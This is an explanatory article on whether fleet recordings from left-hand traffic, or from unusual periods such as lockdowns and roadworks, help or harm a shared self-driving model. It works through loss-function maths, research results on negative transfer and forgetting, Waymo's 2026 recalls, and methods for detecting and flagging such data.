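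Uber and Lyft have both chosen Baidu as a partner for Britain, according to Newsbeast's *Ταξί χωρίς οδηγό αναμένεται να κυκλοφορήσουν στο Ηνωμένο Βασίλειο τον Σεπτέμβριο*, a Greek summary of a BBC report. Uber also plans to test cars in London with Pony.ai, another Chinese developer, according to UA.News' *Uber and Pony.ai plan to launch robotaxis in London*. So London may become the first city where several systems developed in right-hand traffic drive on the same roads as one developed in left-hand traffic. If regulators required all of them to report interventions in the same way, the systems could be compared far better than they can be from the companies' separate announcements.

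Tesla's case is different because its customers do the driving. It released its driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), in Australia and New Zealand in September 2025, its first release in left-hand traffic. The driver must watch the road and remains responsible. The release shows that Tesla considered the software good enough to sell, but not how well it keeps left.

Tesla's fleet is also the closest real counterpart to the hypothetical French fleet with a car in Kent. Most of Tesla's cars drive on the right, but customers in Australia can record left-hand traffic. It's unclear whether Tesla trains one model on both or a separate one for each side, so we can't tell from the release whether combining the data does any harm. Most of Europe drives on the right, so the main obstacle there was regulation, and Tesla sought approval through the Dutch vehicle authority.

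### When recordings cannot leave the country

The law sometimes prevents a company from sending foreign recordings to the server where it trains its shared model, so those recordings cannot improve or damage the model.

China has some of the strictest rules on vehicle data. Provisions in force since October 2021 classify video from outside a car as "important data" if it includes faces or number plates. Companies must store such data in China and can send it abroad only after passing a government security assessment. Ordinary street video nearly always contains a face or a number plate, so the rule covers most of what a driving model learns from. Foreign companies also need a licensed Chinese partner to make detailed maps.

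In January 2025, Tesla's chief executive Elon Musk told investors that China would not let the company take its training video out of the country, while the American government would not let it train its system in China. Tesla instead used simulation and publicly available online videos of Chinese streets. Musk said bus lanes, which cars may use only at certain hours, were a particular difficulty. After Tesla released the software in China the following month, owners posted videos of their cars entering bicycle lanes. Traffic keeps right in both China and the United States, so these mistakes came from other differences between the two countries.

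Companies have a few ways around an export ban:

- They can train a separate model inside the country. The recordings then never mix with those from elsewhere, so they can neither help nor harm the model that other countries use.
- They can buy a local system. Mercedes-Benz, for instance, works with the Chinese company Momenta on driver assistance for its cars in China.
- They can reproduce local conditions from public video, maps and simulation, as Tesla did. This gives the shared model some local examples, but not the ones that its own cars recorded.
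- They can keep the recordings in the country and export only model updates, as in federated learning. Lawyers would have to establish whether an update computed from restricted recordings is itself restricted.

Europe's rules are less of a barrier. Faces and number plates count as personal data under European and British law, so a manufacturer needs a legal basis for recording them and safeguards for sending them to some countries. But Britain and the European Union recognise each other's data protection as adequate, so recordings from Kent can normally go to a server in France. The law would not stop the French manufacturer from mixing left-hand and right-hand traffic in its training data.

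Export rules therefore separate data by country, not by side of the road. They can keep Chinese recordings out of an American model even though both countries drive on the right, while letting British recordings into a French model even though those countries drive on opposite sides. China's rules restrict data leaving the mainland, not data entering it, so Baidu could bring its left-hand recordings from Hong Kong to the mainland, subject to Hong Kong's privacy law, and train on them together with its much larger collection from right-hand traffic.

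## When does data from abroad make a shared model worse?

Data from abroad can make a shared model worse if the road doesn't show which country the car is in, or if the operator trains on the foreign recordings last. In published tests, training on data from several places at once has mostly helped or made little difference, while updating a finished model on new data alone has sometimes made it much worse. None of these tests used a production fleet, and only a few included both left-hand and right-hand traffic.

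Researchers call it negative transfer when adding training data from one place makes a model perform worse in another. For the French manufacturer, this would mean that adding the Kent recordings makes the model drive worse in Lyon.

### A road with no clues

The simplest case is the empty, unmarked lane from the first section, which looks the same in both countries. Suppose drivers keep *d* = 1.75 metres from the centre, to the right in France and to the left in Britain, and a share *p* of the recordings comes from Britain. The input is the same for both countries, so the model has to give a single answer, *a*, measured in metres to the right of the centre. If training minimises the squared error, the average loss is:

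L(a) = (1 − p)(a − d)² + p(a + d)²

The loss is lowest where its slope is zero:

2(1 − p)(a − d) + 2p(a + d) = 0, so a = d(1 − 2p)

The model predicts a weighted average of the two positions, which no driver in either country chose. With 10% of the data from Britain, it drives 1.40 metres from the centre instead of 1.75. At about 24%, a car 1.8 metres wide begins to cross the centre, and at 50% the car drives along the middle of the road.

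Other training losses give different results. Zhu and colleagues trained AnyD on the absolute error, which is minimized by predicting the median. As long as most recordings are French, the median stays within the range of French driving, so the British recordings do almost no harm in France. But in Britain, the model would drive on the wrong side of every such road.

Some planners instead learn how probable each path is and pick one at random according to those probabilities. Diffusion Planner, for example, samples its path. On a road with no clues, a planner of this kind picks the British side with probability *p*:

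| Share of data from Britain | Squared error | Absolute error | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.72 m right of centre | 1.75 m right | Left side 1% of the time |
| 10% | 1.40 m right | 1.75 m right | Left side 10% of the time |
| 50% | On the centre | No single best answer | Left side 50% of the time |
| 90% | 1.40 m left | 1.75 m left | Left side 90% of the time |

A small share of foreign data is much more dangerous in a model that samples paths than in one that averages them. At 1%, the averaging model's path shifts by 3.5 centimetres, too little to notice. The sampling model usually picks the correct side, but over 100 independent decisions its chance of picking the wrong side at least once is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. A single wrong choice can cause a head-on collision like the one in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*. A planner that always takes the most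 probable path avoids this problem in France as long as most of the data is French.

The 100 decisions have to come from separate occasions, such as leaving 100 different car parks. A planner replans several times a second, but these plans aren't independent, because once the car is on one side of the road, its position affects the next plan.

If 100,000 cars each record the same amount every week for a year, one car's week in Kent makes up about one part in 5 million of the fleet's data. It would move the averaging model by less than a thousandth of a millimetre. The share could grow if the manufacturer started selling cars in Britain, or if it picked out unusual recordings for training, as in some of the selection methods described earlier.

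### When the model can tell the countries apart

Most roads do contain clues to the country. The model can then give different answers to different inputs, and the overall share *p* matters less than the probability that a particular input *x* comes from abroad. Calling this probability *q*, the squared-error model predicts:

a(x) = d(1 − 2q)

Bayes' rule gives the odds:

q / (1 − q) = p / (1 − p) × P(x | abroad) / P(x | home)

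Suppose 10% of the recordings are British and the camera records a type of road sign that is 99 times as likely to appear in France as in Britain. The odds that the input is British are 1/9 × 1/99, or 1 to 891, so *q* is about 0.1%. The car drives only 4 millimetres from where it should be, even though 10% of the recordings are still British.

The model needs stronger clues to recognise the country with less data, so a clue of the same strength works less well in Britain. If a sign is 99 times as likely there as in France, the odds are 11 to 1 in favour of Britain, and the model assigns France a probability of about 8%. It would therefore drive 29 centimetres too close to the centre. A second, independent clue of the same strength would reduce the error to a few millimetres.

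This calculation assumes that the model learns the correct probabilities, which a real network may not do. A region index removes the uncertainty if the model learns to use it. Lane directions on a map can also remove it, as with the policy in *TerraZero*.

The car's own position on the road is also a clue to which country it is in, and relying on it could be dangerous. In the combined recordings, cars that drive steadily on the left are almost always in Britain. If a car in France moves left to pass a parked van, the model might therefore treat it as being in Britain and keep it on the left. A model trained only on French recordings would have seen drivers use the left mainly for overtaking and then return to the right. This is a guess, and checking it would take a closed-loop test.

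### What happened when researchers combined the data

Naeinian and colleagues, who found the tenfold rise in error, also trained the same planner on Boston and Singapore together, and this did no visible harm. With the standard backbone, the planner had these results on nuScenes:

| Training and test | Path error | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Boston only | 0.60 m | 0.32% |
| Singapore only | 0.87 m | 0.58% |
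| Average of the two, weighted by number of test scenes | 0.73 m | 0.45% |
| Both cities together | 0.69 m | 0.22% |

The combined model's error of 0.69 metres is higher than the Boston model's 0.60, but the combined model was also tested on scenes from Singapore, where errors were larger. Its test set contained 77 scenes from Boston and 73 from Singapore, so its error should be compared with the weighted average of the two cities' errors.

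The combined figure could still mask worse performance in Boston. If the error fell to 0.65 metres in Singapore, for instance, it must have risen to 0.73 in Boston. The combined model also had 3.80 hours of training data, compared with 2.12 for Boston and 1.68 for Singapore, and the extra data may have made up for some interference between left-hand and right-hand driving. This difference in data matters less to an operator, since adding foreign recordings always adds data.

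By the same calculation, combining the cities also lowered the path error for 17 of the other 19 backbones and the collision rate for 15. Two of the backbones have identical combined results at every time step, so one set of figures is probably a copying mistake. Many of the planners trained on one city were also poor, which made them easy to improve on.

NAVSIM gives results for each city. The table compares planners trained only on the test city with planners trained on all four cities. Latent TransFuser is a version of TransFuser that works without lidar. Scores are out of 100:

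| City | Share of training hours | TransFuser, own city | TransFuser, all four | Latent TransFuser, own city | Latent TransFuser, all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas | 72% | 89.2 | 88.4 | 87.2 | 87.0 |
| Boston | 12% | 73.3 | 81.4 | 72.2 | 79.3 |
| Pittsburgh | 10% | 52.9 | 75.7 | 51.7 | 74.4 |
| Singapore | 6% | 41.0 | 59.9 | 44.6 | 67.2 |

The three cities with less data gained a lot from training on all four cities. One of them was Singapore, which drives on the left, although 94% of the combined data showed right-hand traffic. All 19 versions of TransFuser scored higher in Singapore when trained on all four cities, by 10 to 35 points.

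The score for Las Vegas, which supplied most of the data, fell slightly in 13 of the 19 versions. The average change was −0.4 points and the worst was −2.4. Mild negative transfer could explain this, but so could chance differences between single training runs. Even if the drop is real, data from Boston or Pittsburgh could have caused it as easily as data from Singapore. The NAVSIM score also may not detect wrong-side driving, which is the mistake that left-hand data would cause.

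*Don't Test Where You Trained* (2026) tests how one city's data affects the others by removing Pittsburgh, which made up about 9% of the training scenes, and training again. For two planners that use sensors, including Pittsburgh raised the score there by about 11 points and changed the score in the other cities by less than one point. The researchers repeated the training with different random starting points, and the gain in Pittsburgh appeared in every comparison, so it is unlikely to be luck.

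But traffic keeps right in Pittsburgh. The same experiment with Singapore removed would come much closer to answering the question about the Kent recordings. It would need only the public dataset and an extra set of training runs.

Models that predict where other road users will go show a similar pattern. Demmler, Häringer and colleagues (2025) used 274 hours of driving from Stuttgart, Germany, and Sunnyvale, California, in *Beyond Features*. Their model makes six guesses about where each road user will be after six seconds, and the error is the distance from the closest guess to the true position. Training on both places gave an error of 0.71 metres in Stuttgart, the same as training on Stuttgart alone. In Sunnyvale, which had less data, the error fell from 0.71 to 0.58 metres.

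Demmler and colleagues conclude that adding a smaller dataset from a second country can also improve predictions in the first. In Stuttgart, the improvement was only one or two centimetres on some measures, which is too small to support that conclusion from single runs. But the American data clearly did not make predictions there worse.

*Towards Generalizable Trajectory Prediction Using Dual-Level Representation Learning And Adaptive Prompting* (2025) reports a test that combines three datasets. Predictions improved on most measures for nuScenes and the American dataset Argoverse 2, and stayed about the same for Waymo's dataset, the largest of the three. A manufacturer with a huge French fleet should therefore expect little benefit in France from adding British recordings, and would need a sensitive test to detect a small loss.

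Much of this evidence has little bearing on differences between left-hand and right-hand traffic. *Unveiling Transferability in Trajectory Prediction via Latent Scene Embeddings* (Westny, Axelsson and colleagues, 2026) is one of the broadest studies of transfer between driving datasets, comparing 24 datasets in 552 pairs. Only one of its vehicle datasets, nuScenes, includes left-hand traffic. Three pedestrian datasets come from Cyprus, where traffic also keeps left, but they don't record vehicles.

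### When the model is too limited for both countries

A model can know which country it is in and still be unable to use that information. Turns at junctions are a simple example, because the wide turn and the tight turn swap between France and Britain:

| | Left turn | Right turn |
|---|---|---|
| France | Wide (+1) | Tight (−1) |
| Britain | Tight (−1) | Wide (+1) |

Suppose a simple model adds one number for the direction of the turn and another for the country. No pair of numbers fits all four combinations of turn and country, because the effect of turning left depends on the country. If left and right turns are equally common in both countries, the model that minimises the squared error predicts 1 − 2*p* for every left turn and −(1 − 2*p*) for every right turn. This is the same factor as on the road with no clues, even though the model receives the country as an input.

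A neural network can easily learn a combination like this, but it may have to learn thousands of them with a limited number of parameters. Westny and colleagues point out that cars have strict limits on computing power and response time, so they can't run the largest models. They also cite earlier work in which irrelevant or poor-quality data made models worse, and recommend choosing the most relevant datasets instead of combining all of them.

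Limited capacity might explain some of Naeinian and colleagues' results. The two backbones whose path error rose when the cities' data was combined were both frozen, so training on driving could change the planner but not the image features. One of them, a large I-JEPA network, had an error of 0.74 metres with the combined data, compared with a weighted average of 0.65 for the two single-city models. When training could also change the features, the same network did slightly better with the combined data (0.63 against 0.66). However, a third frozen backbone of the same general kind improved when the data was combined, so this explanation remains uncertain.

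Recordings from Guangzhou caused a clearer drop in performance in an older planner, but not in AnyD. Traffic in Guangzhou keeps right, so a change of side can't have caused that drop.

Extra capacity helps some cities more than others. When Zhu and colleagues increased the number of attention heads in AnyD from one to two, the average error fell from 1.09 to 1.00 metres in cities with plenty of data but barely changed in those with fewer than 10,000 images (1.27 and 1.28). Three heads worked best for both groups. With five or seven, the improvement disappeared in the cities with less data, perhaps because the model began to memorise their few examples.

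### Training on the foreign data last

The order of training can matter more than the amount of foreign data. Suppose the manufacturer has a finished French model and, to save time, trains it further on only the Kent recordings. This further training rewards the model for driving well in Kent and does nothing to preserve its driving in Lyon. On a road with no clues, *p* is effectively 100% during this stage, however many French recordings the model was trained on before. Researchers call the resulting loss of earlier abilities forgetting.

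Demmler and colleagues trained their prediction model on Argoverse 2 and then on their own, mainly German, data. The second round of training raised its error on Argoverse 2 from 0.60 to 0.82 metres, or by 37%. A model that had never trained on Argoverse 2 had an error of 0.99 metres there, so the first model had forgotten only part of what it had learned. Traffic keeps right in both datasets. In *H2C* (2025), which also covers predicting other road users' paths, the rate of badly wrong predictions on the first task rose by 28.76% after the model had learned two more tasks.

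Forgetting can be much worse for a planner that controls the car. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *ContinualDrive*, took two finished planners and updated them on seven groups of nuPlan scenes, one group after another. They then tested them in closed loop while other vehicles followed their recorded paths. In the main run, Diffusion Planner had these scores, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Version of Diffusion Planner | Score |
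|---|---|
| Before any update | 0.823 |
| Updated group by group, all parameters | 0.538 |
| Updated group by group, adapters only | 0.318 |
| Updated group by group, adapters with replay | 0.828 |
| Updated on all groups together, adapters only | 0.822 |

Adapters are small trainable modules added to a network whose other parameters stay fixed. Here they made up less than 1% of the planner's parameters, but updating only the adapters harmed the planner more than updating every parameter did. An operator therefore can't assume that an update is safe because it changes few parameters.

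Replay means mixing stored examples from earlier training into each update. Li and colleagues stored only 512 examples from each completed group of about 11,000 to 100,000, which was enough to prevent the collapse. The French manufacturer could do the equivalent by mixing French recordings into every update on British data.

Most of the damage came from one group, labelled "stationary". The planner performed poorly at the end of the sequence when this group came last. When other groups followed it, their updates largely repaired the damage, and in one such order the final score with adapters alone was 0.776. A fleet's model could likewise be at its worst right after an update on foreign recordings and recover after the next update on home recordings. Until then, cars that had received the first update would drive with the damaged model.

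Replay protected only what Li and colleagues had stored. It began after the first group of scenes and included nothing from the planner's original training, so it couldn't prevent damage from the first update. They also tested a group of high-speed scenes that they never used in the updates. With replay, Diffusion Planner's path error in those scenes rose from 4.70 to 7.92 metres, although a change in the training setup may explain part of the rise. A manufacturer that stored only city driving from Lyon might find its model worse on French motorways after an update.

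None of the 24 main runs measurably improved its starting planner's closed-loop performance. The test had only 56 scenes from the seven groups, too few to detect small changes. With 630 scenes, even Diffusion Planner with replay had a slightly lower score after the updates, falling from 0.851 to 0.820.

Two other results concern how an operator should check an update before sending it to the fleet:

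- For PlanTF, the other planner, path error improved in 6 of 12 runs, but the closed-loop score fell in all 12. An operator that looked only at path error would have approved half of these updates.
- In the main run, a PlanTF update changed whether the planner passed or failed in more than a quarter of the scenes outside the group it was learning, on average. Gains offset many of the losses, so the average fall in the pass rate for those scenes was only 0.6 to 6 percentage points, depending on the training method. Comparing the old and new models scene by scene would reveal failures that the average hides.

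The seven groups were types of scene from the same cities, not different countries. They were also loosely labelled, and in five of them, fewer than 5% of the training scenes were of the type the group was named after. Li and colleagues say their training recipe may have contributed to the collapse, because they left out a smoothing step that Diffusion Planner normally uses. So we can't use these figures to predict how much an update on Kent recordings would harm a French model. But they show that an update can badly damage a planner even when the country and side of the road stay the same.

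Federated learning can have a similar problem, because a car in Kent trains its copy of the model only on its own recordings before the server averages the updates.

### When there is too little foreign data

A combined model may also fail the country that supplied less data. Training minimises the error over all recordings:

L = (1 − p) L(home) + p L(abroad)

If 1% of the recordings are British, the rest are French, and the error is the same in both countries, halving the British error lowers the total error by 0.5%. A 0.5% improvement in France lowers it by about as much. A model with limited capacity may therefore get steadily better in France while it still makes basic mistakes in Britain, and those mistakes would barely raise the overall error.

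Singapore's score in the NAVSIM test fits this description only partly. With the standard backbone, the planner trained on all four cities had its lowest score in Singapore. It still did much better there than a planner trained only on Singapore data, even though Singapore made up a small part of the large shared dataset.

An operator can give the smaller country more influence by showing its recordings to the model more often. Westny and colleagues did something similar when they trained the model that compares their 24 datasets. They gave each example from dataset *i* a weight based on the dataset's size, *nᵢ*:

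weight ∝ 1 / nᵢ^α

With α = 0, every recording counts equally, and with α = 1, every dataset does. Westny and colleagues chose 0.5 as a compromise. If the French manufacturer had 99,000 French clips and 1,000 British ones, the British share of training would change as follows:

| α | British share of training | Predicted position in France on a road with no clues |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1.72 m right of centre |
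| 0.5 | 9% | 1.43 m right |
| 1 | 50% | On the centre |

Giving British recordings more weight, the usual remedy when a model neglects Britain, can increase the harm in France. If the model minimises squared error and can't tell the countries apart, giving them equal weight would make it drive down the middle of the road in both. If the model had learned to use a region index, the manufacturer could give the British recordings more weight without moving French cars towards the centre.

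## What happens when the data come from an unusual period?

The way traffic runs in a country can also change over time, so a fleet can collect misleading recordings without going abroad. The model learns the wrong behavior from the old recordings if the change is permanent, and from the most recent ones if it is temporary. In the first weeks, an operator may not be able to tell from the data whether the change is permanent.

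### How a regime can change

The clearest permanent changes happen when a place switches the side of the road it drives on. Sweden moved from left-hand to right-hand traffic in September 1967, and Iceland did the same in May 1968. Okinawa, where the American authorities had made traffic keep right since 1945, went back to the left in July 1978. Samoa moved from right to left in September 2009. These switches all came before manufacturers trained driving models on fleet data, so they can't show how a shared model would perform after one.

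Other changes are temporary, seasonal or confined to one place:

| Change | Example | Older recordings | Recordings made during the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent switch | New side of the road or national speed limit | Wrong wherever the rule has changed | Correct from now on |
| Passing anomaly | 2020 lockdowns | Useful again afterwards | Mainly useful for a similar event |
| Recurring season | Snow, holiday traffic | Correct for the rest of the year | Useful again next year |
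| Local exception | Roadworks | Correct everywhere else | Correct only there, until the work ends |

Driving can be temporarily unusual after a country permanently switches sides of the road. When Sweden switched, accidents fell at first, perhaps because people drove more carefully than usual. If so, recordings from those weeks would have shown cars on the correct side but driven more cautiously than normal.

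Roadworks can even move traffic to the other side of the road for a few kilometres. On a French motorway, for example, cars may be sent down part of the opposite carriageway, to the left of the central barrier. The recordings then show drivers correctly using what is normally the wrong side. Cones and signs usually mark the exception, so a model can learn it without changing how it drives elsewhere.

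### How driving changed during lockdown

The 2020 lockdowns greatly reduced traffic. Earlier studies reviewed in *Effect of COVID-19 restrictions and fuel prices on traffic volume and offenses* found falls of 9% to 93%. *A Descriptive Analysis on the Impact of COVID-19 Lockdowns* cites falls of 57% in Greece and 30% in Qatar. The falls varied so widely that lockdown data from two countries can differ almost as much as data from before and during a lockdown.

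Speeding became more common in many places during the COVID-19 pandemic. According to *Global impact of COVID-19 pandemic on road traffic collisions*, it rose by 39% in Spain, 22% in Estonia, 16% in France and 10% in Denmark, and extreme speeding offences in Britain rose by 236%. These figures show how often people broke the limit, not how much faster they drove. A Greek study found that average speeds were only 2.27 km/h higher than its forecast for a year without lockdown.

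Comparisons of this kind may also reflect a change in who was driving. In *Investigating the Effect of COVID-19 on Driver Behavior and Road Safety*, Al-Hussein, Li and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem by testing the same 30 people before, during and after lockdown in Malaysia. Each person drove the same car along the same 25 km route, between 9 a.m. and noon in clear weather. Average speed rose by 1.25 km/h during lockdown, and speeding violations rose from 208 to 216 per driver.

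Only the ten youngest drivers showed statistically significant changes. Their average speed rose from 46.76 to 51.56 km/h. Their aggressive steering events rose from 138.5 to 160.3, then fell back to 138.3 after lockdown. But Al-Hussein and colleagues compared up to ten measures in each of five overlapping groups of drivers, so chance alone could have produced two or three significant results.

Lockdown made the roads emptier, so the distribution of driving scenes, P(x), changed a lot, while the correct response to a given scene, P(y | x), probably changed much less. A model trained only during lockdown might have too little practice with dense traffic, but most of what it learned about empty roads would still apply.

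### Forecasts before and during the pandemic

Evidence on how models performed during the pandemic comes from forecasting, not self-driving. *Share, Collaborate, Benchmark* (2023) compares 12 model setups for forecasting travel demand. Some models were trained only once, while others kept training as new data arrived. The study's error measure is close to ordinary percentage error when errors are small.

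In stable conditions, the best model had an error of 0.08, or about 8%. Errors rose sharply for every model when the pandemic began. They rose least for a network that kept training on new data, but its error still more than doubled, rising by 0.119 from its usual level of about 0.09. Errors stabilized after a few months for the models that kept training.

That recovery shows that retraining can help during an anomaly. But a model adapted to lockdown may not forecast well once normal travel returns, because it then has to adapt back.

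A forecaster can also keep its old data and correct for the unusual period. *Traffic Forecasting on Traffic Moving Snippets* (2021) describes a simple method that starts from the average 2019 traffic for a given city, weekday and time, then adapts it to 2020 using the previous hour's traffic. For example, if the last hour had 40% of its usual traffic, a forecaster might expect about 40% of the usual traffic in the next hour. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Traffic Congestion Prediction* (2026) takes a related approach in Alameda County, California, considering the pandemic's effects alongside weather and season.

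These results probably overstate the danger to a driving model. A forecasting model has to predict how much traffic there will be, whereas a driving model detects the traffic around it. It can respond to an empty road without information about whether the cause is a lockdown or a Sunday morning.

### Giving recent recordings more weight

Operators can try to keep a model current by giving newer recordings more weight. If the weight halves every six months, a recording that is *m* months old has this weight:

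weight = 2^(−m/6)

Suppose the French manufacturer keeps the last 24 months of recordings, with the same amount from each month, and a three-month lockdown ends today. With equal weights, lockdown makes up 3/24, or 12.5%, of the training data. With the age weights, its share is:

(1 − 2^(−3/6)) / (1 − 2^(−24/6)) = 0.293 / 0.9375 ≈ 31%

The same calculation gives the share of recordings made under a new permanent rule:

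| Recordings | Equal weights | Weight halves every six months |
|---|---|---|
| Lockdown that ends today | 12.5% | 31% |
| Lockdown that ended 6 months ago | 12.5% | 16% |
| Lockdown that ended 12 months ago | 12.5% | 8% |
| Permanent rule that began 3 months ago | 12.5% | 31% |
| Permanent rule that began 6 months ago | 25% | 53% |
| Permanent rule that began 12 months ago | 50% | 80% |

After three months, recordings from a lockdown have the same share of the total weight as recordings from a permanent change would, because the weights depend only on age. Giving recent recordings more weight helps if the change is permanent and hurts if normal traffic is about to return. In this example, age weighting gives lockdown recordings too much influence for about eight months after lockdown ends, until their share falls below the 12.5% they would have had with equal weights.

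The calculation assumes that cars recorded as much during lockdown as before it. If the fleet's driving had fallen by 57%, as traffic in Greece did, the lockdown share on the last day would be about 16% instead of 31%.

Even a 31% share of lockdown data might have little effect on the model's average speed. If the model can't distinguish the periods and minimises squared error, it predicts a weighted average, as in the last section. An increase of 1.25 km/h during lockdown would make it drive about 0.4 km/h too fast. A model that samples from recorded driving is more of a concern, because it could occasionally copy extreme speeding.

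A switch of driving side is far more serious, and age weighting responds to it too slowly. On a road with no clues about which side to use, the car would keep to the old side, which is now wrong, until more than half of the training weight comes from data recorded after the switch. This takes 12 months with equal weights and about five and a half months with the age weights.

An operator should instead use the date of the switch to separate that country's old recordings from its new ones. It could remove the old recordings, mirror them where possible, or label them with the old rule so that the model can learn the difference. Governments announce such switches well in advance (Iceland passed its law three years before the change), so the operator would have time to prepare.

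### Waymo and closed freeway lanes

Roadworks are much more common than switches between left-hand and right-hand traffic. In 2026, they led Waymo to recall 3,871 cars, all those with its fifth-generation system that could travel on freeways without a driver. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted to the American road safety regulator, NHTSA, describes the events that led to the recall. In April, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed freeway lanes.

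The filing attributes this to two possible faults, which could occur together. The system sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone, and it sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. More recordings of roadworks might improve recognition, but they wouldn't necessarily help a car that recognises the cones and still drives between them to avoid something else.

Waymo began installing new software on 16 June and began returning to freeways on 25 June. The update improved recognition, gave construction zones higher priority and made cars slow down when they detected they might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned construction zones better and allow more remote assistance.

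Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) offers a more general explanation, that sudden roadworks can make a road differ from the detailed map made in advance. This may have contributed, but Waymo doesn't blame its maps or its training data in its filing. Whatever the cause, the cars drove on stretches of road that are normally open but that signs or cones marked as closed.

The problem continued after the June update. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, reports at least eight similar incidents between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November Waymo made a change to reduce its cars' exposure to closed lanes, but three days later, according to Infobae, three more cars entered lanes closed with cones.

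California barred Waymo from its freeways on 11 November (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*), and the company then stopped freeway driving across the country. On 19 November it filed a second recall, which covered 4,488 vehicles according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). The company said it was still working on a remedy and knew of no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents (The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*).

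These counts don't give a failure rate, because they leave out how many construction zones the cars handled correctly. The June update may have prevented many other incidents. But the later incidents show that a fix for one set of roadworks may not work for the next, even in a country where the company has driven for years, always on the same side of the road.

### Telling a lasting change from a passing one

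A drift detector monitors a stream of data and raises an alarm when it changes by more than chance would explain. For a driving model, the stream could be the average daily difference between its planned paths and those of human drivers. One common method, the cumulative sum, adds up the days when the error is unusually high:

S(today) = max(0, S(yesterday) + z − k)

Here *z* is how many standard deviations today's error is above its usual average, and *k* is an allowance for ordinary variation. The detector raises an alarm when *S* exceeds a threshold *h*.

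With *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 5, an error that rises by one standard deviation and stays there adds about 0.5 a day to the total, so the alarm comes after about ten days. A three-day weekend with the same rise adds only about 1.5, and the total then falls back towards zero. If the daily errors are independent and normally distributed, a false alarm occurs about once every two and a half years.

This detector can ignore a bad weekend, but a three-month lockdown would trigger it just as a permanent change would. To prevent a 90-day lockdown with the same rise in error from triggering it, the operator would have to raise *h* above 45. A permanent change of the same size would then go undetected for about three months. In general, a detector that relies on duration can't flag a permanent change until the change has lasted longer than the longest anomaly the detector is meant to ignore.

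Larger changes trigger an alarm sooner. If switching sides of the road raised the error by ten standard deviations, the alarm would come within about five days even with *h* = 45. But a short, severe anomaly could trigger it just as quickly, so a fast alarm doesn't mean the change is permanent.

While it waits for the anomaly to pass, the operator can train a second model on recent data and compare both models on each new day's recordings. If the older model starts to do better again, the anomaly has probably passed. This comparison is more useful than an official end date. In Japan, for instance, trips did not return to normal as soon as restrictions ended.

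Some detectors keep a window of recent data and drop the older part when a test shows that it differs too much from the newer part. After a lockdown begins, such a detector may drop the recordings of normal traffic, which become useful again when the lockdown ends. An operator should therefore archive old recordings instead of deleting them. The archive also lets the operator account for seasons by comparing this January with last January instead of with the previous autumn.

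Roadworks are harder to detect because they affect few cars. The seven cars in the May incidents were about 0.2% of the recalled fleet, too few to move a fleet-wide average much. A separate detector for each stretch of road would be more sensitive, but with 1,000 stretches and the settings above, the operator would get about one false alarm a day. The operator could reduce false alarms by waiting until several cars had trouble in the same place, but more cars would then drive into the roadworks before the alarm.

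## How can unusual data be found and handled before central training?

An operator that trains centrally can check each recording before the model learns from it. The least demanding check, which takes almost no computing power, compares the recording's position and date with a table of which side of the road traffic uses in each place. It would normally flag the recordings from the French car's week in Kent.

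### Looking up the place and date

A few rows of such a table might look like this:

| Area | From | Until | Traffic keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainland France | Start of records | Now | Right |
| Great Britain | Start of records | Now | Left |
| Hong Kong | Start of records | Now | Left |
| Okinawa | 24 June 1945 | 29 July 1978 | Right |
| Okinawa | 30 July 1978 | Now | Left |

Rows for whole countries would be too coarse, since a row for China would wrongly list Hong Kong as driving on the right. The dates matter only where a rule has changed. Engineers can add columns for other rules, such as turning on red, and for known unusual periods, such as a lockdown.

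The lookup fails in several situations:

- *Missing positions.* Satellite signals don't reach tunnels and underground car parks, and an operator may delete positions to protect drivers' privacy. The car could avoid the privacy problem by looking up the regime itself and sending only "left" or "right".
- *Borders.* A bridge over the Takutu River links Guyana, where traffic keeps left, with Brazil, where it keeps right. A clip recorded on the way across shows both, and drivers need not change sides exactly on the border. The operator can split the clip and drop the part around the changeover.
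- *Private land.* Ports, quarries and factory sites can set their own traffic rules.
- *Temporary layouts.* Roadworks are missing from the table until someone enters them.

The table also gives only the rule, which drivers sometimes break. If a British visitor to France keeps left by mistake, the recording is correctly labelled as right-hand traffic but shows a car driving on the left.

### Which side do oncoming vehicles pass on?

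The recording itself usually shows which side traffic keeps to. Oncoming vehicles pass on the car's left in right-hand traffic and on its right in left-hand traffic. Software that already detects other vehicles can count the passes on each side.

Some counts will be wrong. A parked car facing the camera can look like an oncoming one, for example, and so can a vehicle on a parallel road. Suppose the software misreads 10% of passes, independently of one another, and the server goes by the majority:

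| Passes counted | Chance that the majority is wrong |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% |
| 5 | 0.86% |
| 9 | 0.09% |

Even a 0.09% error rate is high when foreign recordings are rare. If the server checks a million clips with nine passes each, and 1,000 of them are British, it will find about 999 of the British clips but also misfile about 890 French ones. Almost half of the clips marked as left-hand traffic would be French. If the operator required eight of the nine passes to agree, the server would misfile fewer than one French clip in ten million, but it would find only 77% of the British clips. A person could look at the undecided clips, or the server could add up the passes over a whole trip.

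These figures depend heavily on the errors being independent. If someone has swapped the left and right cameras in the car's settings, every pass is wrong, and counting more passes doesn't help. If 1% of the clips have this fault, the error rate can't fall much below 1%.

Roundabouts provide a second check of the driving side that works without other vehicles. On a French roundabout, the car bears right, curves left around the island and bears right again to leave. In Britain, each turn is in the opposite direction. The car's motion sensors record this sequence, but the server needs a map or an image to confirm that the car was on a roundabout and not a winding road.

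Behavior checks can also reveal temporary layouts, such as French roadworks that send cars onto the opposite carriageway. Oncoming vehicles there still pass on the left, so the first check correctly indicates right-hand traffic, but the map shows that the car is driving against the normal direction of its lane. That combination suggests roadworks rather than a British road, where oncoming vehicles would pass on the right.

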